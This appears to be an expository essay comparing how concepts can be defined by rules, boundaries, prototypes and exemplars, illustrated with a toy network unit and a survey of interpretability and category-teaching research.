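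Ordinary trees test one feature at a time ("Is the bar longer than 4?"), which doesn't suit U's diagonal boundary. A tree that divides the bars into ten ranges of length and uses the best brightness cut-off for each approximates the diagonal with ten steps and gets about 2.5% of bars wrong. It would need about 25 steps to bring this down to 1%, which the formula "x + y exceeds 10" achieves in one line. But the tree can handle the odd corner by adding just one test, for brightness above 9, to the length range from 9 to 10.

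The easiest definition to find depends on the kind of statement the program searches for and how strongly it favors short ones. If each extra condition has to improve accuracy by at least two percentage points, the program will leave out U's exception, which improves it by only one. A preference for short rules is reasonable, but it removes rare exceptions first.

Cynthia Rudin objected in 2019 to using fitted rules to explain a model's important decisions. If a rule always matched the model, we could use the rule instead. If it doesn't, it is sometimes wrong, and the person relying on it may not know when. U's full definition always matches the unit, so it could replace the unit. Nobody has such a definition for most units in large networks, so her objection applies to them, and people need to know which inputs a rule gets wrong as well as how many.

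### Logical combinations of labels

Fitted rules help only if their features mean something to people, so a rule about the brightness of a single pixel would not help. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas therefore built definitions from things people had already labelled in pictures, such as water or the colour blue. Network dissection had given each unit the single label that matched it best. Mu and Andreas instead combined labels with "and", "or" and "not" to get definitions such as "water or river, but not blue".

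Their program starts with the best single labels, tries adding another label to each, keeps the most promising combinations and repeats. It scores each combination by overlap, as network dissection does. For a scene-recognition network, the average score rose from about 6% with one label to about 10% with up to ten, a large improvement on a low score. The labels made sense together in roughly two-thirds of the units they checked by hand. In the rest, the definitions joined unrelated things, as we would expect for polysemantic units.

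They also used the definitions to change the network's answers. If a unit that helps recognise one kind of scene also responds to something unrelated, pasting that thing into a picture should push the network towards the wrong answer, and in several cases it did. This is better evidence than a matching score, because the definitions predicted results that nobody had used to write them.

We can try the method on U with the earlier labels "long" and "bright" (above 5), which scored 58% each. "Long and bright" scores 48% and "long or bright" scores 65%, so the program would choose "long or bright". Either combination would predict U correctly for 74% of bars, but "long and bright" wrongly excludes 25% of all bars, while "long or bright" wrongly includes 26%. If the program had a label for bars in the odd corner, excluding them would raise the score only from 65% to 66%.

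Engineers can also build a system from such definitions rather than recover them afterwards. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, did this for medical records. Their system labels a patient as having a condition such as anxiety if the record contains at least one item from a list. A doctor starts each list with one obvious item. The program then proposes others that would improve its predictions, and the doctor accepts or rejects each one. She might accept a drug for anxiety but reject "other insomnia", even if it would improve the predictions.

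The system uses the list itself, so the definition can't be unfaithful. But Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method with simulated users rather than doctors, and it works only for concepts that people already have, so nobody would list a unit like U. When no combination of familiar labels fits a machine concept, people may need a new word for it.

### Written descriptions of units

Most definitions of units in language models are now short descriptions in ordinary English, written by a language model. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI described a method that others have since adapted. They gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a unit in an older model, GPT-2 XL, with a number for how strongly each word activated it. GPT-4 wrote a description of the unit, such as "references to movies". Then, given only the description and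 some other passages, GPT-4 predicted how strongly each word would activate the unit. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

They did this for all 307,200 units in the older model. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more, and most scored far lower.

A description with a high score isn't necessarily a good definition. Suppose someone describes U as responding more strongly the longer and brighter the bar is. If we predict U's value from the sum of length and brightness for every bar, the correlation with its real value is 0.84, which would put the description among the best in that study. But the description leaves out that U doesn't respond to half of all bars, and it predicts the strongest response for the longest, brightest bars, where there is none. A more accurate description,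 that U's value is the sum whenever the sum exceeds 10, gets 0.96 and still leaves out the exception for the longest, brightest bars.

Huang and colleagues set a stricter test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They treated a description as a claim that the unit responds to every text the description covers and to no others, and they checked for both kinds of error. "Very long and very bright", the description suggested by U's nine strongest bars, is wrong in both ways. Huang and colleagues also tested whether changing a unit's value changed the model's output as the description would predict. For example, if a unit stands for years, giving it the value it has for a different year should change what the model writes about the date. They applied both tests to OpenAI's highest-scoring descriptions. Even these had high error rates, and changing the units'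 values had little or none of the expected effect.

The methods have improved since 2023. Researchers now mostly describe the features of sparse autoencoders rather than single units. Paulo and colleagues, who showed the value of examples from a feature's whole range, also reduced the computation needed for scoring by asking a model only whether a given passage would activate the feature, not how strongly. But better scores are hard to interpret if the scoring is unreliable. In 2025, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested the common scoring methods by deliberately making descriptions far too broad or far too narrow, and found that many of the scores barely changed.

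*FADE: Why Bad Descriptions Happen to Good Features* (2025), by Puri and colleagues, splits the single score into four parts: whether people can tell what a description covers, whether the feature responds to those things, whether it responds to anything else, and whether it affects the model's output as the description suggests. This helps distinguish a bad description from a unit that has no good one. For example, if a unit responds to cats and cars, no single phrase describes it well, including "cats" and "animals".

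Written descriptions can also be vague in a way that formulas can't. "Sad texts" is as vague as "long and bright", so two careful readers could apply it differently. When a language model does the scoring, it applies its own cut-offs, so a description may work well for the model and badly for a person.

### Can a model define its own concepts?

We could ask a language model how it sorts things, but it might give a definition it has read instead of the one it follows. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a small version of Claude added 36 and 59. One part of the network worked out roughly how large the answer was while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it gave the definition of addition taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is correct but doesn't describe what it had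 done.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis and colleagues, tested how often language models misuse concepts they can define correctly. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to recognise, produce and edit instances of that concept. In one example, GPT-4o explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it agreed that the word didn't rhyme.

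Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so a few questions are enough. If a model can give the definition but then fail in ways no person would, we learn much less about it from the same questions. They call this false appearance of understanding a Potemkin, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

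They report a 55% failure rate for recognising instances, on a scale where 100% means guessing. Guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, so the models answered only about 28% of them wrong. For producing and editing instances, the failure rate was 40%, without this scaling. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind those of 2026, so we can't tell from these figures how often current models fail.

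People are probably also less consistent than the argument assumes. Many students can recite what a sonnet is and still misidentify one, so a fair comparison would give people the same tasks as the models. But the main point doesn't depend on exactly how often people or models make such mistakes. If a model defines a haiku correctly and then sorts poems by some other standard, its definition describes the human concept, while its sorting follows a different machine concept with the same name. People who trusted the definition would predict the model's answers badly.

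Models can sometimes state a definition they have not read. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained language models on many separate examples of what an unnamed mathematical function did to particular numbers. The training never included the function's definition. Afterwards, the models could sometimes write out the definition, which they must have worked out from the examples, but they were unreliable, especially with complicated functions. This shows that a model can define something it learned about, but that may not be the rule that one of its own units follows.

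Gurnee and colleagues' July 2026 work is about internal representations that a model can put into words. A model that can describe some of its representations well may be unable to describe others, because nothing in training requires a network to have words for every property its units track.

A more direct approach is to train models to describe their own internal workings, as Li and colleagues did in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They gave models examples of internal features paired with descriptions, and examples of what happened when researchers changed the models' internal values. The trained models could then describe features they hadn't seen in training. A model generally explained itself better than a different model explained it, even when the other model was more capable, which suggests that it was using information about itself that the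 other model lacked.

Such descriptions are therefore useful, but people still need to check them against what the features do. A model that learns from descriptions that omit rare exceptions will probably omit them too. If it described U as firing when the sum exceeds 10, someone would still have to test U on a very long, very bright bar.

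## How the four modes are related

Someone who has U's full definition can work out the other three modes. She can draw the boundary, list any number of bars that make U fire, and calculate their average if she knows that the bars are evenly spread. Starting from one of the other modes usually takes some extra knowledge, and the result tends to leave out U's exception.

To get from a boundary to a prototype, for example, she has to know which inputs are common. U's boundary is the same whichever bars are in the collection, but the average bar that makes U fire is (6.61, 6.61) when the collection includes all bars and (9.33, 1.33) when it includes only bars with a brightness below 2.

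### From prototypes to a boundary

Two prototypes and a way of measuring distance determine a boundary, the set of points equally far from both prototypes. The average bars for U are (6.61, 6.61) when it fires and (3.45, 3.45) when it doesn't. Their midpoint is (5.03, 5.03), so with straight-line distance the boundary is the line x + y = 10.06. This line omits the exception in U's rule but is very close to the rule's diagonal, so someone who goes by the closer average is right for about 98% of bars.

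The distance measure matters as much as the prototypes. If a difference in length counts twice as much as a difference in brightness, the same two averages give the line 4x + y = 25.15, which is right for only about 80% of bars. If she adds the differences in length and brightness instead of measuring in a straight line, 23% of all bars are equally far from both averages. For these bars, such as (9.5, 1), she would have to guess whether U fires.

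Adding prototypes can lower accuracy. Suppose we add (9.5, 9.5), the middle of the odd corner, as a second prototype of bars that don't make U fire. Accuracy falls from 98% to 93%, because the new prototype also captures bars such as (8.5, 8.5), which do make U fire. If we then add two more prototypes of bars that make U fire, at (8.5, 9.5) and (9.5, 8.5), the five together are right for over 99% of bars. But the three we added aren't typical of much. If we kept adding prototypes until every remembered bar had its own, we would have an exemplar theory.

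### Conceptual spaces

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed the idea of sorting by distance into a general theory. In his conceptual spaces, the dimensions are qualities such as hue or weight, and a concept is a region. He proposes that natural concepts, roughly those people learn without much instruction, are convex. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. If two shades are both red, every shade between them should be red too.

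Convexity is one way to exclude arbitrary groupings. Otsuka gives the example of "grue", a term from philosophy that covers green things observed before a certain time and blue things observed afterwards.

Assigning each point to its closest prototype produces convex regions if each concept has one prototype and distance is measured in a straight line. The points closer to one prototype than to another all lie on the same side of a straight line, and a region bounded only by such lines can't have a dent. U's region has a dent where the corner is missing, so one prototype for firing and one for not firing can never reproduce U exactly.

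Convexity also lets a learner infer a region from exemplars. Suppose she has seen U fire for bars very close to (10, 0), (0, 10), (10, 9) and (9, 10). If she assumes the region is convex, she can fill in everything between these four bars. She will be right about almost all of it, but will wrongly include half of the odd corner.

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether the classes in trained networks are convex. They used networks for photographs, spoken digits, movement recorded by a wrist sensor, newsgroup posts and microscope pictures of blood cells. They took two inputs that a network put in the same class and marked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their representations. The rest of the network then classified these points, and the score was the share that were put in the same class as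 the two inputs. A second measure followed paths through neighbouring data points, in case the data lay on a curved surface.

The classes were far from perfectly convex, but they scored well above what random labels would give. Scores generally rose when the researchers trained the networks further on those classes. At the last stage, these networks choose the class with the highest of several weighted sums, which makes the regions convex by the first measure whatever the network has learned, so the real evidence comes from the scores at earlier stages.

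Tětková and colleagues also found that classes that were more convex before the extra training tended to be recognised better afterwards. The correlations were only 0.22 and 0.24, so convexity accounted for about 5% of the variation in how well the network recognised different classes, although the researchers call the association strong.

Whether a concept is convex also depends on the space. In the space of U's own value, "U fires" covers everything above 10, which is convex. In the square of lengths and brightnesses, the same concept isn't convex. People see the lengths and brightnesses, so even if a class is convex late in a network, they can't assume that whatever looks intermediate between two photographs in the class also belongs to it. As Otsuka notes, the dimensions that a network learns usually have no specific meaning, so people can't easily tell what lies "between" two inputs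 in the learned space.

### Prototypes and exemplars as estimates

Another way to decide whether a bar makes U fire is to compare how common bars like it are in each group. A group's probability density describes how concentrated its members are at each point. Someone who knew both densities and the size of each group could always choose the likelier answer. A boundary would lie wherever the two answers were equally likely.

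Learners have to estimate the densities from examples. Ashby and Alfonso-Reese showed in *Categorization as probability density estimation* (1995) that the main theories of human concepts correspond to two standard ways of doing this. Prototype models and several boundary models are parametric, meaning they assume a shape for the density and estimate only a few numbers. A simple prototype model assumes that each group forms a round hill, so the learner only has to find the middle. Most exemplar models are nonparametric. They place a small bump on every remembered case and add the bumps together, as Nosofsky's formula does when it adds up the similarities.

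The difference shows up as examples accumulate. The bars that make U fire are spread evenly over a triangle with a corner missing, so a round hill describes them poorly. A learner who assumes one hill per group will never find the exception, even after a million bars. A learner who uses the bumps can find it if the bumps are narrow enough, because about ten of every 1,000 random bars come from the corner, and their bumps will eventually outweigh those of the neighbouring bars.

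With only a few examples, however, the hill can be the safer guess, because a few bumps leave most of the square almost empty. This may be one reason prototype models fitted people's early answers better in Smith and Minda's experiments.

The width of the bumps also matters. If they are too narrow, the remembered cases provide almost no information about new ones. If they are bell-shaped and very wide, they merge into a single hill near the average, and the exemplar model behaves much like a prototype model.

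### A boundary stored as a few borderline cases

A support vector machine is a program that separates two groups by placing the boundary as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side. Those nearest cases are called support vectors. After training, the program can discard all the other cases without changing its answers.

We can try this on the four bars from the exemplar section. U fired for (6, 7) and (8, 4) but not for (3, 4) and (5, 2). The widest gap is between (8, 4) and (5, 2), and the line halfway between them is 3x + 2y = 25.5, which classifies about 91% of bars correctly. Removing the other two bars would not move the line.

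So two exemplars can store a boundary, just as two averages can. But a person who took (8, 4) and (5, 2) for typical bars would misunderstand both groups, and someone who used them as ordinary memories might not realise that they mark a boundary.

A straight line can't follow a boundary with corners, such as U's, so the program has to use a measure of similarity instead. It adds up a new bar's similarities to the support vectors, each with its own weight. This has the same form as an exemplar model, except that the program keeps only the cases near the boundary.

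### Are networks exemplar models in disguise?

Kernel machines are programs that classify a new case by its weighted similarities to stored training cases. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) argued that neural networks trained in the usual way are approximately kernel machines too, even though they store only weights.

A very simple model illustrates the argument. It multiplies a bar's length by one weight and its brightness by another, and adds the results. A training step that raises the output for the bar (6, 7) does so by raising the two weights in the proportion 6 to 7. This also raises the output for other bars, in proportion to 6 × 5 + 7 × 6 = 72 for (5, 6) and 6 × 1 + 7 × 1 = 13 for (1, 1). These numbers measure how similar each bar is to (6, 7) for the purpose of training this model.

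In a real network, these numbers change during training, so Domingos adds them up over the whole process to get what he calls the path kernel. The network's final output for a new input is its output before training plus a contribution from each training example. Each contribution is the path kernel for the new input and that example, multiplied by a number that reflects how strongly the error on the example pushed the weights. Domingos concludes that the weights are effectively all the training examples laid on top of one another. He also doubts the common view that networks discover new ways of representing their data.

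However, this kind of similarity differs from resemblance. In the simple model, (6, 7) scores 123.5 with (9.5, 9.5) but only 85 with itself. Domingos regards this as an advantage, because inputs that look very different can count as similar when the model should treat them alike.

Calling the result a kernel machine is also a problem because an ordinary kernel machine gives each stored case a fixed weight, but in Domingos's formula the weight changes with the new input, as he acknowledges. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call this dependence "difficult to interpret". They prefer to say that the change in a network's output at each moment of training has the form of a kernel machine. In their experiments, the kernel helped explain what networks did on simple tasks, but helped less on a harder task about whether parts of a shape were connected.

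Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) object in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* that the formula describes a collection of kernel machines, so there is no single measure of similarity to examine. They also found that real training steps are too large to follow the smooth path Domingos assumes, which causes significant errors. They derived an exact version of the formula for classifiers trained with the standard measure of error, provided that the network initially gives the same output for every input.

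*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026), the newest extension, covers training on random batches of examples, the method engineers use in practice. Its description is approximate and applies to a network's average output over the random choices. In the paper's experiments, the similarity measure came to reflect the classes as training went on.

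That last result suggests that much of what a network learns is in the similarity measure. So networks may be exemplar-like in form without being easy to understand through exemplars. To apply the formula to U, a person would need both the training bars and a record of how the weights changed throughout training. If she had only the bars, she would again have to judge similarity by eye.

### How many examples single out a concept

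In 1995, Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied how few labelled examples a teacher needs. They start with a list of candidate concepts, one of which is correct. The teacher looks for the smallest set of labelled examples that fits the correct concept and no other candidate. The teaching dimension is the number of examples needed for the concept on the list that needs the most.

Suppose lengths, brightnesses and cut-offs all come in steps of 0.1, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible bars. If the learner knows that U fires whenever the sum exceeds some cut-off, two bars are enough to find it. U doesn't fire for (5, 5) but does for (5, 5.1), so the cut-off must be 10.

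U's exception doubles the number of bars the teacher has to show. If the learner also thinks U might not fire when length and brightness both exceed a second cut-off, the teacher has to add (9, 9), which makes U fire, and (9.1, 9.1), which doesn't. If the exception could have different cut-offs for length and brightness, five bars are enough. But if the learner thinks any set of bars might be the right one, the teacher has to show her all 10,201.

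It can be much harder to teach that a rule has no exceptions than to teach an exception. Suppose a learner knows the diagonal rule but suspects that a single bar breaks it. If such a bar exists, the teacher can show it to her, but if none does, she can't be sure until she has seen every bar.

These numbers apply to a learner who eliminates candidates by logic. Someone who judges by resemblance would conclude from (5, 5) and (5, 5.1) that U fires for bars brighter than 5.05, because the two bars differ only in brightness. That rule is right for 74% of bars, and with the settings we used for Nosofsky's formula, she would be barely more than 50% confident in her answers. She would do much better with the two averages, but the averages would hardly help the logical learner, who could conclude only that the cut-off lies between 6.9 and 13.2.

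### When person and machine don't share the assumptions

A person and a machine can start from the same examples or prototypes and still end up with different concepts. Given the same typical cat and typical elephant, a person who uses shape and a classifier that uses texture will disagree about a cat with an elephant's skin, though neither has made a mistake in getting from the prototypes to a boundary.

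The same thing can happen with candidate concepts. If a person considers only rules she can put into familiar words, such as "long" and "bright", extra exemplars may eliminate every candidate without leading her to the right one. A definition avoids this problem if she understands its terms, but somebody has to find the definition first.

Having two modes at least makes such a mismatch easier to detect. The person who counts length twice as much as brightness would predict from the two averages that U fires for (6, 2), but it doesn't, because the sum is only 8. She can learn from this one example near her own boundary that she is giving length too much weight, which she couldn't have discovered from the averages alone.

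### One concept or several?

Even if we can turn one mode into another on paper, they may be separate in a person's head. In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories are different kinds of thing. He thinks people often have all three and use them in different mental processes. Since the three have so little in common, he concludes that psychologists should stop using the word "concept".

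The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf agrees that people represent the same category in several ways, but he thinks this supports pluralism about concepts rather than dropping the term. In his view, concepts of every kind are parts of thoughts, and this shared role gives psychologists a reason to keep the word, much as people use "clock" for both sundials and wristwatches.

Mathematically, an exemplar model with wide enough bumps behaves much like a prototype model, which slightly weakens Machery's case. He could reply that the two models still store different things in memory, and that his claim is about what people store.

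The dispute doesn't affect what U responds to, but it matters for teaching, because people may not transfer what they learn in one mode to another. Some of Asplin's participants, for instance, didn't apply their beliefs about inheritance when they named an animal. Similarly, someone who has learned U's two averages and then reads the full definition might be able to state the exception correctly, but if she has to answer quickly, she might still go by the closer average and get (9.5, 9.5) wrong.

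## Experiments that compare the modes

In 1991, the psychologists Allen and Brooks used drawings of invented animals to test whether resemblance can sway people who already know a rule. They gave people a rule that correctly sorted every animal into one of two groups, let them practise on a few animals, and then showed them new ones. People made more mistakes when a new animal looked like a practised one from the other group.

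Thibaut and Gelaes, in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, argued that two flaws in the original design might explain this. The effect disappeared when they removed both flaws, but returned in their second experiment, where the new items looked more like the practised ones. In five related experiments, people relied more on familiar-looking features than on new-looking ones that met the rule equally well, even when they had known the rule from the start.

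A definition seems to do least to prevent people's mistakes when a new case closely resembles an old one. For example, the bar (9.2, 9.2), which is in U's odd corner, closely resembles (8.9, 8.9), which makes U fire.

### Definitions with and without examples

Examples can also help people use a definition. In three experiments, students at Kent State University and Washington University studied short definitions of abstract concepts. Some then saw examples of each concept, while others spent the time studying the definitions again. In the final test, the students read new examples and said which concept each one illustrated.

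The students who had seen examples scored between 0.74 and 1.67 standard deviations higher than those who had not. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student with examples outscored between 77% and 95% of the students without them. The order of the examples and definitions made little difference.

All the students studied definitions, so these results don't show how well they would do with examples alone. The final test also favoured students who had already seen the concepts applied to real situations. Examples probably add less to an exact definition such as U's, which anyone with a ruler and a light meter can apply. They should add more to a written description of a language model's unit, such as "references to movies", because readers have to decide what counts as a reference.

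### Clear cases or borderline ones

A teacher who can show only a few examples has to choose between clear cases and borderline ones. Basu and Christensen point out in *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans* that machine-learning methods are good at finding a boundary but provide little guidance on how to teach it to a person. In Goldman and Kearns's theory, the ideal teacher of a simple cut-off shows the two cases closest to it, one on each side.

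Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, found that people don't teach like this. They asked 31 participants to arrange photographs of objects by how easy each would be to pick up with one hand, and to label each object "graspable" or "not graspable". The participants then taught the concept to a humanlike robot by holding up photographs and telling it their labels.

Twenty people started with the object they had rated most graspable, six started with the least graspable, and nobody started with a borderline object. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples. Fourteen began with a clear case of each kind and then moved towards the boundary, another fourteen mostly worked from one end of the scale to the other, and three showed only graspable objects.

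Those three were all among the 16 participants who could talk freely to the robot; the other 15 could say only the labels. Khan and colleagues suggest that the three felt they had explained the rule in words and so didn't need counterexamples. That is plausible, but three people are very few, and all three would have been in that group about 12% of the time even if talking freely made no difference.

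The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, so the experiment can't show which strategy works best. But Khan and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for clear cases. Suppose the learner doesn't know which feature matters. She considers every rule that puts a cut-off on a single feature, and picks at random among those that fit the examples so far. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the correct cut-off is 0.5 on one of them. If the teacher shows a positive example at a and a negative one at b on that feature, the learner's chance of misclassifying a new item is:

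error = ((a − 0.5)² + (0.5 − b)² + c) ÷ (2 × (a − b + c))

Here c is the total difference between the two examples on all the irrelevant features. The number of wrong rules that still fit the examples increases with c.

If c is 0, two borderline examples at 0.51 and 0.49 leave an error of 0.5%, while extreme examples at 1 and 0 leave 25%. If the examples also differ by a third of the scale on each of three irrelevant features, c is 1. The borderline pair then leaves an error of 49%, hardly better than guessing, and the extreme pair leaves 37.5%.

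This helps explain when Winston's near misses work. In a near miss, c is 0 because the two cases match in everything except the relevant difference. Two photographs that happen to lie on opposite sides of a network's boundary usually differ in thousands of irrelevant ways, so they may teach a person very little.

### Why idealised examples can teach better

Patil, Zhu and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects people's learning in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (2014). Their 600 online participants learned to sort horizontal lines into two groups by length. Each person saw 20 training lines with feedback, then sorted 60 new lines without feedback. The groups overlapped near the middle of the range, so even the best strategy would be wrong about 22% of the time.

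One group of participants trained on two clumps of lines far from the cut-off, a second on two clumps close to it, and a third on lines spread out on both sides of it. In these three training sets, every line had its likelier label. The fourth group trained on random lines whose labels were sometimes misleading, as they would be in an ordinary sample.

During training, people shown far clumps gave the best answer 90% of the time, compared with 65% for those shown random lines. In the test, people who had learned from far clumps or spread-out lines did better than the other two groups but did not clearly differ from each other. People who had seen only lines close to the cut-off did even worse than those who had seen random lines.

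The researchers had predicted much of this from the version of Nosofsky's formula that raises each group's total similarity to a power. Before raising each total to the power, they added a constant to represent irrelevant memories. A low power represents someone who recalls only a few lines before answering. Earlier experiments with people gave a power of about 4.8, and they used a power ten times higher for a learner with almost unlimited recall.

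Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and someone has learned from the near clumps, with ten lines at 0.435 and ten at 0.565. With their numbers, the formula gives her only a 71% chance of correctly classifying a line at 0.75, although it is clearly long. If her training lines had been at 0.2 and 0.8, the chance would have been 96%. For a line at 0.55, close to the cut-off, the near clumps are slightly better (71% against 65%). A learner with the higher power would classify the line at 0.75 correctly almost every time with either set.

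When people saw two borderline lines side by side, 97% could say which was longer. Patil and colleagues take this as evidence that poor eyesight doesn't explain the results. But during training people saw one line at a time, and remembering a length is harder than comparing two lines on a screen. The advantage over random lines is also harder to interpret than the difference between near and far clumps, because the random set differed in its labels as well as its lengths.

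Training with idealised examples may also be useful outside the laboratory. Hornsby and Love reported in 2014 that it improved people's classification of mammograms. The network's values can often give a teacher a hint of how ambiguous each case of a machine concept is, which she may not know for a human concept.

That hint would be misleading for U. U's value for (8.9, 8.9) is 17.8, far above the cut-off of 10, so the bar looks like a very clear case, but it is right beside the odd corner. Idealising the examples can hide the corner completely. Someone who sees only clumps of bars at (8, 8) and (2, 2), and classifies each new bar by the closer clump, will be right for 99% of bars but wrong for every bar in the corner.

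What people do with the cases they see also matters. Morgan and Johansen discuss Yamauchi and Markman's hypothesis that people who practise sorting items learn what separates the groups, while people who practise filling in missing features learn what is typical of each group. Some later results supported this, but in other experiments people mostly learned rules from both kinds of practice.

Filling in missing features might be a good way to study U. A person would see that a bar of length 3 makes U fire, guess the bar's brightness, and then learn the actual value, which is always above 7. About one in six of the bars that make U fire is longer than 9. After several of these long bars, she might notice that their brightness is never above 9, which she could easily miss if she only practised saying "fires" or "doesn't fire".

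### Examples that a network chooses

Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, trained a "teacher" network to choose examples for a "student" network and then tested the examples on people. Two networks that learn together can develop a private code in which, for example, a picture of a giraffe means "dog". Milli and colleagues therefore trained the student on random examples first, and then trained the teacher to choose examples for it.

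In one experiment, each concept covered lines of two typical lengths, such as 4 and 16. Half of the 60 participants saw two random examples of each concept, and the other half saw the teacher's choices, which usually included one line near each typical length. Participants then rated how likely five other lines were to belong, and a concept counted as correct only if they judged all five correctly. Participants got 18% of the concepts right with the teacher's examples and 8% with random ones. Random ratings would get about 3% right.

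Even the better score is low. Many people seem to have assumed that each concept had a single typical length. When the network showed them lines of 4 and 16, which were in effect two good prototypes, they averaged them and expected a line of 10 to belong as well.

The other experiment used coloured shapes and concepts such as "red" or "red circle". The teacher's task was to choose two examples that shared only the relevant properties, such as a large red square and a small red circle for "red". It did this in 87% of its pairs, compared with 36% of random pairs. The 80 participants then sorted new images correctly 76% of the time with the teacher's examples and 71% with random ones, where guessing would give 50%. People tended to give too much weight to colour, which the teacher could not take into account because it had learned from a network rather than from people.

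Choosing examples well therefore helped only a little. Milli and colleagues also picked all the concepts themselves, so the experiments don't show whether a network could teach people a concept that had formed inside it.

### Predicting a machine's answers

Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to comparing the modes on language models. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a test in which people read a description of a feature and chose which of two similar texts activates it. They averaged 87% correct over 50 questions with the best descriptions and 63% with those from a competing method. Borowski's participants got 92% with example photographs, but they were studying an image classifier and choosing between opposite extremes, so we can't tell from these numbers whether descriptions or examples work better.

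*Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares decision trees with tables that give each feature a weight. People either predict the system's answer or change one feature to get a different answer. For U without its exception, the table would give length and brightness equal weights and set a cut-off of 10. Both formats express a definition, so this comparison is about how best to present one mode.

An older experiment covers more of the modes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had 32 undergraduates predict the answers of neural networks that judged whether a film review was positive or a person's income was above $50,000. They tested five kinds of explanation:

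- a rule that covers the input, such as "if the review contains this word, the answer is almost always positive";
- a decision-boundary explanation, which edits the input step by step until the answer changes;
- a prototype explanation, which shows the most similar of 20 or 40 stored cases and the features that make it similar;
- a method called LIME, which gives weights to the five features that seem to matter most near the input;
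- a combination of all four.

In one of Hase and Bansal's two tests, students studied 16 inputs with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations and predicted the answers for those new inputs again. In the other test, students saw an input and the network's answer, and predicted its answer for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal made sure the network was wrong on half the inputs, so students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer.

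Before seeing any explanations, the students answered correctly about 70% of the time on new inputs and 63% on altered ones. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added and how highly students rated them on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Change on new inputs | Change on altered inputs | Rating (reviews) | Rating (incomes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | +0.9 | +5.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
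| Decision boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Combination | −2.1 | +7.4 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The prototype's gain on altered inputs is the only statistically significant change in the table. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of data instead, LIME also had a significant gain of 11 points on the income data. But they made 20 comparisons in all, so chance alone would produce about one significant result.

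The experiment is too small to rank the modes, with only about four students for each combination of explanation and type of data. On altered inputs, students given prototypes did 7 points better than students given decision boundaries, but the margin of error for that difference is about 14 points. The students given prototypes were also predicting a different network, because the method needs a network that uses prototypes.

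In one question, the network classified a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive. It classified an altered version, which began "A teary film" and had two other words changed, as negative. After seeing explanations, students got only 7 of 13 answers right. The rule explanation had given "bittersweet" as the reason for the positive classification, which didn't help once that word was gone.

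This happens because such a rule gives a sufficient condition but no necessary ones. A similar rule for U might be "if the length is above 6 and the brightness is above 5, U fires", which is right for 95% of the bars it covers. But if the length falls to 4, the rule doesn't apply, and U may or may not fire. The experiment therefore didn't test a full definition, which would also have covered the altered inputs.

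The prototype explanations seemed to help only when students could see them next to the input. In the test on new inputs, students had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, and some said this was difficult. The combined explanations did no better than the best single one. People may have had too much to read, or may not have known what to do when the explanations conflicted.

Jasper van der Waa and colleagues compared fewer modes in a study, published in 2021, of a system that gives advice on managing diabetes. Some people saw the rule behind a piece of advice, others saw an example of a similar situation, and others saw no explanation. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Neither rules nor examples led to better decisions, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

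In 2022, Leon Sixt and colleagues compared counterfactuals and concept displays with plain examples. They asked 240 participants to work out which attributes an image classifier used to tell two kinds of invented creature apart. The plain examples were images arranged by the classifier's answers. Participants did better with these than with displays of concepts taken from the network, and about as well as with counterfactuals, although counterfactuals made some attributes easier to identify. This arrangement also gives people some information about the boundary, so the study did not test exemplars alone.

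In 2020, Vivian Lai, Han Liu and Chenhao Tan used tutorials to help people spot fake hotel reviews. Some contained guidelines from scientific papers, and others contained examples with explanations from a model. The tutorials improved people's judgements, and those from simple models were more useful than those from more accurate neural networks. However, the experiment scored people on recognising fake reviews rather than on predicting the model's output. In Chen and colleagues' terms, it measured knowledge of the task boundary, so it is weak evidence of how well people understood the model's own concept.

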